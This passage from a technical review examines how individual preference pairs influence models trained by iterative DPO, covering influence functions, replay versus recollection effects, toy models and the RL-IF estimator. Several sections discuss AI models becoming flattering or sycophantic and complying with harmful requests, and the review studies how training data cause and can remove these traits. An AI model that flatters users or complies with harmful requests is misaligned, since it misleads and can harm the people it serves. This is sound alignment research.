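Work on supervised fine-tuning suggests that the choice of edit matters more generally. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to select 2.5% of the examples that affected whether a model would decline to answer an unanswerable question. Across four models, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses shifted the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. An influence ranking can therefore be useful for choosing which examples to rewrite even when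 it predicts the effect of deletion badly. But a successful rewrite doesn't prove that the original example caused the behaviour.

Xiao and Aranguri obtained their largest reduction, 84%, by removing whole sources. Twenty language models had supplied the responses, and a variant of the probe identified four whose winning responses appeared unusually often near the top of the ranking. They dropped every pair that contained a response from any of the four. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would have removed about 37% of the pairs, so the larger reduction also involved removing much more data. The rankings didn't agree on which four models to remove.

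Valuing a few sources is also easier than valuing hundreds of thousands of pairs. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the results of training on different combinations of sources without running all of that training. In DPO tests on two very small models, the error in these estimates was about as large as the variation between repeated training runs.

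### A score belongs to a pair and a model

Zhang and colleagues, whose work on valuable preference data was mentioned in the first section, found that training only on the pairs with the highest scores for good behaviour can backfire. They took 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on them with DPO. At several checkpoints, they scored every pair by its effect on 3,000 validation pairs, using the influence function without its inverse Hessian. That leaves a product of two gradients, much like TracIn at a single checkpoint. They divided the pairs into thirds by score and continued training on each third separately.

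Training on the lowest-scoring third raised the loss on 300 test pairs and pushed the average test margin below zero, as expected. Training on the highest-scoring third lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, while the average margin kept growing. Loss and margin normally move in opposite directions, but they can rise together because the loss is almost flat at large margins. A few pairs with huge margins pull up the average but barely reduce the loss, while shrinking margins on many other pairs increase the loss. Only the middle third improved both measures steadily. The resulting rule, the truncated influence function, keeps pairs whose scores fall between a lower and an upper threshold.

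Zhang and colleagues blame the validation labels, which are subjective and so give an imperfect target direction. In their view, training on pairs that match this direction too closely leads to overfitting. The problem may also be that the scores estimate the effect of a small step from the checkpoint, while continuing to train on a third of the data moves the model much further. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Under either one, a high score is evidence that a pair pushes the model in a certain direction now, but much weaker evidence that more training on similar pairs would improve the model.

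Computing exact scores for the 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on one GPU for the Llama model, while a substitute took five minutes. The substitute combines a pair's current margin with the difference between its loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the validation data. It keeps pairs in the middle range of both. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 64% of pairs it selected gave a win rate of 84.0% on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 77.6% for training on all the data. Training on only the discarded pairs gave a win rate of 64%.

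Both parts of the substitute depend on the model, and Zhang and colleagues found that the pairs selected for different models overlapped only partly, with more overlap within a model family. Filtering by GPT-4's quality scores, the same standard for every model, raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on one small benchmark from 74% to 80% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62% to 52%.

In an iterative pipeline, the different models may be successive checkpoints of one model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, explain why the influence of an example might change sign between them. They measure influence by how the losses of two examples vary together over plausible weights near the current checkpoint. If the two losses tend to fall together, training on one example helps with the other. Suppose the network is in transition between an old solution and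 a new one, with probability $p$ of being in the new one. The covariance of the losses then includes the term

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in the expected loss on example $i$ between the two solutions. The term is largest halfway through the transition. It is positive if the new solution makes both examples easier, and negative if it makes one easier and the other harder.

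They checked this in a toy network that first learns to tell animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. Training on "dog" helps the network with "sparrow" during the first stage and hurts it during the second. Leave-one-out retraining showed the same pattern, and removing an example for a short window hurt the network most when the window fell on the predicted peak of the example's influence. In language models, they found that the influence of tokens such as delimiters changed suddenly at known stages of learning.

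Hu and colleagues found related shifts from round to round in a driving simulator. Early in training, the records that most taught the model to slow down were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the situation. Later, the top records came from situations similar to the target one. Near convergence, most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. None of these experiments used preference pairs, but their results are a good reason not to reuse a pair's score from one round in the next.

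### Which half of the pair matters?

The DPO gradient is a difference, $g_w-g_l$, so a pair's score splits into a part from the chosen response and a part from the rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the chosen response usually matters more. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. The results below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on UltraFeedback prompts. The model's win rate before DPO was 12.7%.

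| Chosen response | Score with the worst response as rejected | Rejected response | Score with the best response as chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8 | High | 33.6 |
| Medium | 26.7 | Medium | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | 36.5 | Worst | 36.5 |

Improving the chosen response added almost 11 points to the score, while changing the rejected response moved it by less than three. A further test held the chosen responses fixed and changed only the rejected ones, to widen or narrow the gap in quality. A wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

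The gradient explains part of this. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones, as in some of the stored datasets from the last section. With a small $\beta$ and a model still close to its reference, $\sigma(-m)$ is about one half for every pair. The average of $g_l$ over responses sampled from the model is exactly zero, because the response probabilities must sum to one. To a first approximation, the rejected term therefore averages to zero, leaving supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The next-order term penalizes drift from the reference model. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, online DPO with fixed chosen responses scored 37.6 and continued fine-tuning scored 35.8. On Open Assistant prompts, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

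This result doesn't transfer fully to iterative DPO, where the pipeline usually picks the worst of several samples as the rejected response. That response is not a random draw from the model, so its gradient doesn't average to zero. The result also concerns general quality rather than a specific trait. In the pairs that Xiao and Aranguri flagged, the rejected response was often a refusal, and training against refusals could plausibly do as much harm as training towards compliance. Splitting each pair's score into the parts from the chosen and rejected responses would help to show whether it does.

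### How accurate are the scores?

Most of the evidence so far concerns groups of examples. To test individual scores, someone has to remove individual examples, train again and compare. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, did this for methods that follow the training run step by step. In their definition of removal, example $z$ is missing from the update at step $s$, and every other batch stays as it was. For plain gradient descent, the standard estimate of the resulting change is

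$$f(\theta_T^{\setminus z})-f(\theta_T)\approx\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$$

where $T$ is the last step and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $t$. TracIn credits an example with its immediate effect. This formula estimates how much of the effect is left at the end, by carrying the missing update through every later step in the bracket.

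However, developers rarely use plain gradient descent to train language models. The usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Removing an example changes both averages, which affect updates for many steps afterwards. Deng and colleagues derive a corrected method, AdamW-influence, which tracks small changes in the weights and both averages together. It takes about three times as much computation as the uncorrected version. Hu and colleagues did not have this correction and used plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam-type optimizers.

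Deng and colleagues ran the language model test closest in size to the ones above. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 512 instruction examples in batches of eight, removed 50 of the examples one at a time, and measured the effect of each removal on a summarization dataset. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones.

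| Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Assuming plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |

If the estimates and the true effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.665 means the method puts two random examples in the right order about 74% of the time. At 0.276, the figure is about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. These were also easy conditions, since one pass over the data takes only 64 steps. The learning rate was scheduled to rise for 100 steps, so it never reached the values in the table.

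The error grows with the learning rate because the method treats each update as a linear response to a small change in the weights, and this approximation is less accurate for larger steps. The errors accumulate over the remaining steps, so scores are less accurate for examples used early in a run than for those used near its end. On digit classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when only a few steps remained. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On the same classifiers, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could at least indicate which scores to distrust.

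Removing 30,000 pairs by rank cut a harmful behaviour by more than half, even though single-example scores can be this inaccurate. Goodfire's main ranking came from activations, so the accuracy figures don't apply to it directly, but its gradient ranking also reduced the behaviour. If errors are independent from pair to pair, they largely cancel in a sum over thousands of pairs, but errors with a common cause, such as a wrong assumption about the optimizer, don't. So within a round, a claim like "this kind of pair made the model comply" can have good support even when a claim about one particular pair does not.

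Deng and colleagues tested supervised learning, and none of these studies reports the same comparison for individual pairs in a DPO round. The dependence on length still creates a trade-off for iterative training. In online DPO, where each batch is its own round, there is only one update to approximate, so the local score should be very accurate. But such a short round includes almost none of the example's eventual influence, which comes through the later batches that the updated model generates. Longer rounds include more of that influence but make the estimate less accurate.

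### What the local score takes as given

Every score in this section treats the round's starting weights, prompts, responses and labels as fixed. Suppose a third-round pair has a flattering response labelled as preferred, and gets the highest score for flattery. Removing the pair and repeating the round may well give a less flattering model. But the model that wrote the flattering response would be unchanged, and would probably write similar ones if asked again. The seed data or the first-round pairs may have given that model its tendency to flatter, but they receive no score unless the pipeline reuses them in the third round.

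Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because the model collects the data it is then trained on. Their filtering results depend on this loop. When filtering improves the model in one round, that model collects the next buffer, so the savings over a full run include the benefit of better data in later rounds, which is not included in any record's score.

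Xiao and Aranguri could trace the problem beyond the preference pairs to the models that wrote the responses, because there were 20 such models and they could drop four. In an iterative pipeline, a single model has often written every response in the round. Dropping its responses would leave no data to train on, and explaining why it wrote them requires going back to the rounds that trained it.

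## What would it mean to remove an example when later data depend on it?

Suppose a human-labelled pair made a model slightly more flattering, and the model then wrote the responses for three rounds of DPO. Measuring the pair's influence by deleting it and retraining requires a decision about what to do with the three later datasets. The replay effect is the change in the final model when those datasets are left unchanged. The recollection effect is the change when the retrained model writes new responses and the judge labels them. The two effects are the same if the whole dataset was fixed before training.

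### Replay and recollection

The distinction predates preference training. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) needed it in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* to study the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing. One can test a new image classifier on a file of labelled photographs because the choice of classifier doesn't affect the photographs. But a new way of placing advertisements changes what users see and click on, and so changes the data that later versions of the system learn from. Bottou and colleagues conclude that replaying recorded data works only if one knows how everything on the path from the change to the measurement would respond. They also accept deliberately asking a narrower question, such as how a change would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", as long as one states this assumption and keeps checking it.

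For iterative DPO, replay is a narrower question of this kind. It suits a developer who plans to retrain on the recorded files with some pairs deleted. Someone who wants to know why the pipeline produced a flattering model, or what it would produce if it ran again without certain labels, should look at the recollection effect instead. Measuring that effect takes far more work, because every later round needs new responses and new judgments.

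Rege defines recollection exactly, in terms of occurrences. An occurrence is one use of one example at one point in a particular run, and removing it means setting its weight in the training update to zero. The model still generates the responses and the judge still labels them, but the model does not learn from them. Everything before that update stays the same, because an example can affect later data only after the model has trained on it. From then on, the altered model generates the data.

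In iterative DPO, recollection keeps the other pairs from the removed pair's round and collects new data starting with the next round. If we also collected that round again, the pair might come out differently, and it would no longer be clear which example we had removed. Recollection would be the same as replay if we kept the later rounds fixed too. The two are therefore the same for a pair in the last round, since there are no later rounds to collect again.

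Generating responses involves chance, so a single run has many possible futures. Let $c$ stand for one possible future, that is, all the prompts, responses and labels of the later rounds. In the original run, future $c$ has probability $q(c)$ and leads to a final model with behaviour $f(c)$. Write $q^-(c)$ and $f^-(c)$ for the same quantities without the occurrence. The two effects are then

$$\text{replay}(c)=f^-(c)-f(c),\qquad \text{recollection}=\sum_c q^-(c)\,f^-(c)-\sum_c q(c)\,f(c)$$

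The replay effect is specific to one recorded future, while the recollection effect compares two averages. Even under replay, the weights and any reference model copied from them can change, because they are not part of $c$.

One could also ask how this particular run would have gone without the example, given the same random draws. For generated text, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats sampling as a fixed calculation plus random noise, infers noise that would have produced the recorded text, and reuses it with an altered model. The average difference over all possible noise is again the recollection effect, but each comparison varies much less by chance.

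### Three choices behind every attribution question

Rege classifies attribution questions by the unit one removes, the behaviour one measures, and what happens to the later data. These choices are independent, and two methods that make different choices can disagree even if both are accurate.

The restarted pipeline of Xu and colleagues uses the human-labelled pairs in both the first and second rounds, so the choice of unit matters. Deleting one of these pairs from the dataset removes two occurrences, whereas removal under Rege's definition applies to one occurrence at a time.

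Even when the data are fixed, an example's influence depends on when the model trains on it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines removal as Deng and colleagues do, by leaving the example out of a single training step and keeping the later batches unchanged, which gives a replay effect. Influence functions give two copies of an example the same score wherever they appeared in training. But in Wang and colleagues' estimates for Pythia-410M, a small language model, influence on the final model was high very briefly at the start of training, low for a long stretch, and then gradually higher towards the end. An early example also loses influence if many similar ones follow, because the later ones teach the model much the same thing.

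The table shows how four definitions combine the three choices.

| Definition | Unit | Later data | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | one use of an example in one step | recorded batches | final model's loss |
| Hu and colleagues | one record in the current round | none beyond the current round | the model near that round |
| Liu and colleagues | one use of a record in one update | new data from the altered model | a stand-in for the final model's reward |
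| Rege | one occurrence in one run | average over new data from the altered model | any measure of the final model |

### How the two effects are related

The recollection effect splits into an average replay effect and a term for the shift in later data. Rege proves this for a small change in an example's weight, using the product rule. For complete removal, adding and subtracting $\sum_c q(c)f^-(c)$ gives a similar identity:

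$$\text{recollection}=\underbrace{\sum_c q(c)\,\big[f^-(c)-f(c)\big]}_{\text{expected replay effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_c\big[q^-(c)-q(c)\big]\,f^-(c)}_{\text{shift in later data}}$$

The expected replay effect, which corresponds to the optimization effect, is the average change in final behaviour when the altered model is trained on each sequence of later data the original model might have produced. The other term, which corresponds to the sampling effect, measures how removing the example changes the probability of each sequence and how much the final behaviour differs between sequences.

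The shift term depends only on how $f^-(c)$ differs between futures, because probabilities sum to one and adding the same constant to every $f^-(c)$ therefore leaves the term unchanged. If removing the example makes flattering datasets less likely, and training on those datasets makes the model more flattering, the shift term is negative for a measure that rises with flattery.

The term is zero when the later data do not depend on the model, as with a stored dataset. It is also zero if every possible future leads to the same final behaviour, however much the data change. It can also be zero by cancellation, when the futures that become more likely have the same average outcome as those that become less likely. The term is large only if the removal still affects the weights when the model generates new data, the data respond strongly to that difference, and the resulting datasets lead to clearly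 different models.

### When the effects have opposite signs

The shift term can be large enough to reverse the sign. Rege shows this with a two-option bandit, a simple learning problem in which the learner picks A or B and sees only the reward for that option. The probability of picking A is $p$. After a reward, the log odds move towards the option picked, by a step size divided by the probability of picking it. Without a reward, the log odds stay the same.

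The learner starts at $p=0.25$, picks A and receives a reward, which raises $p$ to 0.5. It then picks once more, in a round where A always earns a reward and B nearly always does. The step size in this second round is greater than one. Rege proves that, if B earns a reward often enough, slightly increasing the weight on the first reward lowers the average final $p$ under replay but raises it under recollection.

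For example, suppose B gives a reward 95% of the time, the second step size is 1.5, and we remove the first reward completely, so $p$ is still 0.25 when the second round begins.

| Second round | Probability in the original run | Probability after removal | Final $p$ in the original run | Final $p$ after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A, reward | 50% | 25% | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Picks B, reward | 47.5% | 71.25% | 0.047 | 0.043 |
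| Picks B, no reward | 2.5% | 3.75% | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The final $p$ averages 0.511 in the original run. Replay keeps the original probabilities but uses the final values after removal, which gives an average of 0.523. The expected replay effect of removing the first reward is therefore to raise the final probability of A by 0.012. Recollection also changes the probabilities, and the average falls to 0.288. The recollection effect is $-0.223$, the sum of $+0.012$ from replay and $-0.235$ from the shift in later data.

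The positive replay effect comes from dividing the step by the probability of the chosen action. If the recorded learner picked A and got a reward, replaying that record moves the log odds by 6 for a learner at $p=0.25$, but by only 3 for a learner at $p=0.5$. The larger step more than makes up for the lower starting point. But a learner at $p=0.25$ would pick A only half as often, so replay gives it a reward that it usually would not have received.

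Rege's informal explanation describes a reward of zero as the signal that corrects the learner, but under this update rule a reward of zero has no effect. The proof instead relies on the rewarded case above.

A single reward moves $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95, which is a very large step by the standards of language model training. Rege also proves that the gap becomes small when the learning rate is small enough and the probabilities stay away from zero and one. The example shows that the signs can differ, but it is not evidence that they usually do in DPO. DPO does have a milder version of the mechanism, because its weight $\sigma(-m)$ is larger for pairs that the model ranks badly. A model trained without an early example will learn more from later pairs that teach the same thing, if it is trained on them.

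### Why replay information is not enough

Rege shows that replays, however many, are not enough in general to work out the recollection effect. This holds even if we know the probability of every possible future in the original run and the final behaviour that each future would produce for every possible weight on the example.

The proof uses a learner whose state is a single number $s$. After the first round, $s=0$ if the learner used the first example and $s=-1$ if it did not. The second round then produces a 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma s)$ and a 0 otherwise, where $\gamma$ is a property of the environment. The final model is a copy of that digit.

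In the original run $s=0$, so both digits have probability one half whatever $\gamma$ is. The replay effect is zero for either digit, because the final model copies the digit regardless of $s$. The replay information is therefore the same for every $\gamma$. But the recollection effect is $\sigma(-\gamma)-\tfrac12$, which is 0 for $\gamma=0$, about $-0.38$ for $\gamma=2$ and about $+0.38$ for $\gamma=-2$, so no formula that uses only the replay information can give the correct recollection effect in all three cases.

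Restarted iterative DPO is quite close to this construction, artificial as it looks. If we remove one first-round occurrence but keep the second-round data, the final model is the same as before, apart from randomness in training, because restarted training discards the first round's weights. The replay effect is therefore zero for every first-round occurrence and every possible second-round dataset. Yet the first round may have strongly influenced the final model through the responses it led the model to write.

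Replay leaves out how the probabilities of later data change with the weights. A record of past runs may not contain this information, but a developer who still has the model can compute how likely the model would be to write a given response under slightly different weights. The theorem therefore does not rule out estimating the recollection effect from logged data and the model, provided that the labels do not depend on the weights in some unknown way.

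### A worked illustration with effusive answers

A toy model shows how the two effects can diverge over several rounds. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A model answers every prompt either effusively or plainly, and it answers effusively with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-t})$, so a higher $t$ means a more effusive model. Each round has three steps:

1. The model answers 100 prompts twice. A prompt gets one answer of each kind with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the expected number of mixed pairs is $200p(1-p)$. The other pairs have two answers of the same kind and no effect on $t$.
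2. The judge prefers the effusive answer in 80% of the mixed pairs.
3. Each mixed pair moves $t$ by 0.05 towards the kind of answer that won.

Effusive answers win 80% of mixed pairs and lose 20%, a net gain of 60%. The expected rise in $t$ over one round is therefore

$$0.05\times0.6\times200\,p(1-p)=6p(1-p)$$

Now suppose that a human-labelled pair had already raised $t$ by 0.05 before the first round. What happens to the final $t$ if one removes that pair? Under replay, the recorded pairs move $t$ by the same amounts as before, so $t$ ends up 0.05 lower after any number of rounds. Under recollection, the altered model starts with a slightly lower $p$ and generates a different number of mixed pairs. Because $p$ changes with $t$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, a small difference in $t$ before a round becomes a difference after it that is larger or smaller by the factor

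$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[t+6p(1-p)\big]=1+6p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

Starting from $p=0.2$, which corresponds to $t=-1.386$, and using expected values throughout, three rounds go as follows.

| Round | $p$ before the round | Mixed pairs | Rise in $t$ | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 32.0 | 0.96 | $1+0.96\times0.600=1.58$ | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.395 | 47.8 | 1.43 | $1+1.43\times0.210=1.30$ | 2.05 |
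| 3 | 0.733 | 39.2 | 1.18 | $1-1.18\times0.465=0.45$ | 0.93 |

Removing the pair lowers $t$ by 0.05 at first, by about 0.079 after one round, by 0.103 after two and by 0.046 after three. These figures come from an approximation that treats the initial change as very small. The approximation is good, since running the same three rounds from a starting point 0.05 lower gives decreases of 0.079, 0.104 and 0.049.

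The effect of the human-labelled pair compounds while effusive answers are rare and shrinks once they are common. When $p$ is below one half, a more effusive model produces more mixed pairs, and the judge prefers the effusive answer in most of them. When $p$ is above one half, a more effusive model produces fewer mixed pairs, because both answers to a prompt are often effusive. The model trained without the human-labelled pair then has more mixed pairs to learn from, so it catches up.

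If the steps in each round were much smaller, the running product would equal the current value of $p(1-p)$ divided by its starting value. A nudge at $p=0.01$ would grow about 25-fold by the time $p$ reached 0.5, although this would take many rounds because mixed pairs are scarce at first. A nudge at $p=0.2$ would return to its original size at $p=0.8$.

After the third round in the table, replay and recollection give almost the same value, 0.050 and 0.049, even though they differed by a factor of two one round earlier. The removal did change the later data, but the growth and the damping happened to cancel. Agreement at the end of a run is therefore weak evidence that the sampling effect was small earlier. The effect of an example also depends on when it enters. The same nudge would end up multiplied by 0.59 if applied just before the second round, and by 0.45 if applied just before the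 third.

An example's influence can shrink while the trait is still growing. In the third round, $p$ rises from 0.73 to 0.90, while the effect of the early pair falls by more than half. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that some traits rose over successive rounds of continual DPO and in some runs reached an extreme level. The toy model reproduces that pattern, but a rising trait alone does not show whether any one early example's influence is also rising.

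Whether the effect grows or shrinks depends on the judge. If the judge preferred the plain answer 80% of the time, the 6 in the factor would become $-6$, and the first factor would be 0.42 instead of 1.58. A real judge's preference can also vary by prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) divided prompts by whether a reward model scored agreement with the user's bias above or below correction on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less common on the others. One early example could therefore have a growing effect on some prompts and a shrinking effect on others, which a single figure of 80% doesn't show.

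Expected values also leave out random variation. In the first round, chance in wins and losses gives $t$ a standard deviation of about 0.27, more than five times the size of the nudge. If the original and altered runs used independent randomness, measuring the two-round effect with a standard error of half its size would take roughly 160 pairs of runs. Using the same random draws in both runs would require far fewer pairs, because only one or two of the altered model's 200 first-round answers would then differ from the original's.

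The toy's least realistic assumption is that every mixed pair moves $t$ by the same amount, so more mixed pairs mean a larger rise. In real DPO, a pair's updates shrink as its margin grows, and with enough training the number of pairs may stop affecting the result. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that under the Bradley-Terry model the fully optimized result can be independent of how responses are sampled, but they call this independence fragile because real preferences may not fit that model.

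The toy's judge does fit it, with a reward gap of $\log 4$ between the two kinds of answer. If each round of DPO reached the exact solution and then reset the reference model, $t$ would rise by $(\log 4)/\beta$ per round regardless of $p$. At $\beta=0.1$ that is about 13.9, compared with roughly 1 in the toy. The factor would be one in every round, and recollection would leave the nudge unchanged, just as replay does. If the reference stayed fixed at a model from before the nudge, the exact solution would not depend on the nudge. The compounding in the table therefore occurs only if rounds stop well short of the optimum, as real rounds do.

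## Can influence be estimated across rounds without retraining?

Measuring a recollection effect directly takes many repeated runs for each example, which is impractical for thousands of preference pairs. Liu and colleagues derived an estimator, RL-IF, that needs only the recorded run. It calculates how a small change in one example's weight would alter each later update, including through changes in newly generated data (the sampling effect). Leaving out the sampling effect made almost no difference in most of their tests, although Hu and colleagues had warned that the resulting error might compound exponentially over rounds. Both can be right, because the size of the error depends on how far training moves the model and on what carries over from one round to the next.

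### How RL-IF works

Liu and colleagues designed RL-IF for PPO, where round $t$ begins by collecting data with the current weights $\theta_t^{(0)}$ and then takes $M$ gradient steps on those data. They want the recollection effect of one occurrence, example $z$ in step $l$ of round $k$. Instead of removing $z$ outright, they lower its weight slightly and calculate how fast the model's weights would change in response. Call this rate $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ after step $j$ of round $t$. It starts as the example's own contribution to the update, with the sign reversed:

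$$\Delta_k^{(l)}=\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_k^{(l-1)},z)$$

Every later step then changes it according to

$$\Delta_t^{(j)}=\underbrace{A_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)}}_{\text{optimization effect}}+\underbrace{B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}}_{\text{sampling effect}}$$

$$A_t^{(j)}=I-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_x\nabla^2\ell(\theta_t^{(j-1)},x),\qquad B_t^{(j)}=-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_x\nabla\ell(\theta_t^{(j-1)},x)\,\nabla\log P_t(x\mid\theta_t^{(0)})^{\top}$$

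where the sums run over the batch and $P_t(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ generates the data $x$. For the rest of round $k$ the data already exist, so $B$ is zero there.

The matrix $A$ describes the optimization effect. The Hessian term accounts for the slightly different gradient that slightly different weights produce on the same batch. Each step shrinks the difference between the altered and original models in directions where the loss curves steeply upwards, and increases it in directions where the loss curves downwards.

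The matrix $B$ covers the sampling effect and is easiest to read from right to left. Multiplying $\nabla\log P_t$ by $\Delta_t^{(0)}$ gives the relative change in how likely the model is to generate $x$. The other factor, $\nabla\ell$, is the gradient that $x$ contributes once it is in the batch. If removing $z$ makes a later response 2% less likely, it also reduces that response's expected contribution to training by 2%, to first order. The earlier example therefore gets credit for later ones in proportion to its part in producing them, which TracIn omits. $B$ multiplies $\Delta_t^{(0)}$, the disturbance at the start of the round, because the model generates all of the round's data then.

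$B$ is the derivative of an average over all the data the model might have generated, so it doesn't matter here that sampling isn't differentiable. The estimate of $B$ uses the one dataset the model did generate.

The final score is $\nabla f(\theta_T^{(M)})\cdot\Delta_T^{(M)}$. Calculating it forwards would take a separate pass for every example, so Liu and colleagues work backwards. They start from the gradient of the behaviour at the final weights, apply the transposed matrices step by step, and take a dot product with each example's gradient along the way. Each behaviour needs one backward pass over the run, which scores every occurrence.

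For plain gradient descent under smoothness conditions, the first-order estimate is provably close to the true effect if the total amount of later training stays below a limit set mainly by the curvature of the loss. This limit is restrictive for a pipeline meant to change the model's behaviour substantially.

### An extension to iterative DPO

Replacing the PPO loss with the DPO loss is simple, but the reference model needs an additional term. The following derivation is an untested extension of RL-IF.

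When each round resets the reference to the round's starting weights, those weights enter the loss as well as the sampling. The recursion becomes

$$\Delta_t^{(j)}=A_t^{(j)}\Delta_t^{(j-1)}+\big(B_t^{(j)}+R_t^{(j)}\big)\Delta_t^{(0)},\qquad R_t^{(j)}=\frac{\eta_t\beta^2}{b}\sum_{x}\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\;d\,d_0^{\top}$$

Here $d=g_w-g_l$ is the difference between the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses at the current weights, and $d_0$ is the same difference at the start of the round. Differentiating the DPO gradient with respect to the reference weights gives the formula for $R$.

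The new term cancels part of $A$. The Hessian of the DPO loss contains $\beta^2\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\,d\,d^{\top}$, because a model that already prefers the chosen response learns less from the pair. With a fixed reference, an early example's effect fades because it changes the margins on later pairs, and the updates from those pairs then shrink the difference it made. After a reset, the reference has moved along with the model, so every margin starts at zero again and this shrinkage doesn't occur. In a model whose log-probabilities are linear in the weights apart from normalization, the cancellation is exact, and a disturbance passes through a whole round of recorded data unchanged. If the Hessian term shrank the disturbance by 1% per step, an estimator without $R$ would give only 5% of it remaining after 300 steps. Large networks aren't linear in this sense, so the cancellation will be partial.

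Which terms matter depends on the pipeline:

| Pipeline | Influence through weights ($A$) | Through a reset reference ($R$) | Through new responses ($B$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several stages of DPO on stored pairs | yes | if each stage resets it | no |
| Online DPO with a fixed reference | yes | no | yes |
| Continual iterative DPO | yes | yes | yes |
| Restarted iterative DPO | no | no | yes |

Despite the dispute about the sampling effect, an estimator for restarted training has to include it. The last section showed that replay effects of first-round occurrences are zero in this setting, so an estimator that drops $B$ would give every first-round occurrence a score of zero.

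Selecting among responses complicates $B$. In the pipeline of Xu and colleagues, the model writes four responses and a fixed judge keeps the best and worst. All four affect which pair the judge keeps, so $\log P_t$ should include all four log-probabilities, and the pipeline has to store the two responses it would normally discard.

Selection also makes the training data change abruptly as the weights change. With the same random draws, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every response the same. A slightly larger change can alter one word, which changes the rest of the response and leads the judge to pick another pair. Averaged over many draws, these jumps become smooth changes in probability, which $B$ can handle. But removing an example is a finite change, and a derivative can estimate its effect poorly. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are flattering and it writes twelve per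 prompt. About 72% of prompts then have at least one flattering candidate. If removing an early example would cut the rate of flattering responses to 1%, the share of prompts with a flattering candidate would fall to 11%, but extrapolating from the derivative at 10% gives 38%.

A more serious problem is that the estimate uses only recorded responses. If a behaviour occurs in one response out of 1,000, a round of 1,000 independent responses has a 37% chance of not including it. The estimated $B$ then does not directly reflect the behaviour, even if the early example made it twice as common and the judge would have picked it every time. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but developers usually have only one.

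### How large is the sampling effect?

Liu and colleagues compared RL-IF with and without the sampling term on two simulated robots that learn to move, Ant and HalfCheetah. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records from two consecutive rounds of PPO and retrained 32 times for each subset, letting the altered model collect new data. They measured the rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual effects. On FrozenLake, a small navigation game, they removed occurrences individually and measured the linear correlation.

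| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 | not reported |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

In the robot experiments, tracking the disturbance through later updates clearly helped, but adding the sampling term made no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization effect often dominates.

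The test could hardly have shown otherwise, though, because it had only two rounds. Hu and colleagues were worried about errors that compound over many rounds, which can't happen in two. Only first-round records can affect later sampling, and only in the second round.

The sampling term in these tests is also incomplete, because Liu and colleagues use only the probability of the action given the situation instead of the probability of the whole record. A walking robot's actions change its later positions, so its policy affects both which situations it meets and what it does in them. The term leaves out the effect on situations. This shortcut is harmless for a language model with fixed prompts, where the whole response is the action. For the robots, the "full" estimate may be missing much of the effect it is supposed to measure.

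All the scores also have low accuracy. A rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranks, so two estimates can agree with each other while both miss most of that variation. The near-identical results show that the estimated sampling term barely changed the ranking of subsets. Testing whether the true sampling effect is small would require removing the same subsets twice, once replaying the recorded second round and once collecting it again, and comparing the results.

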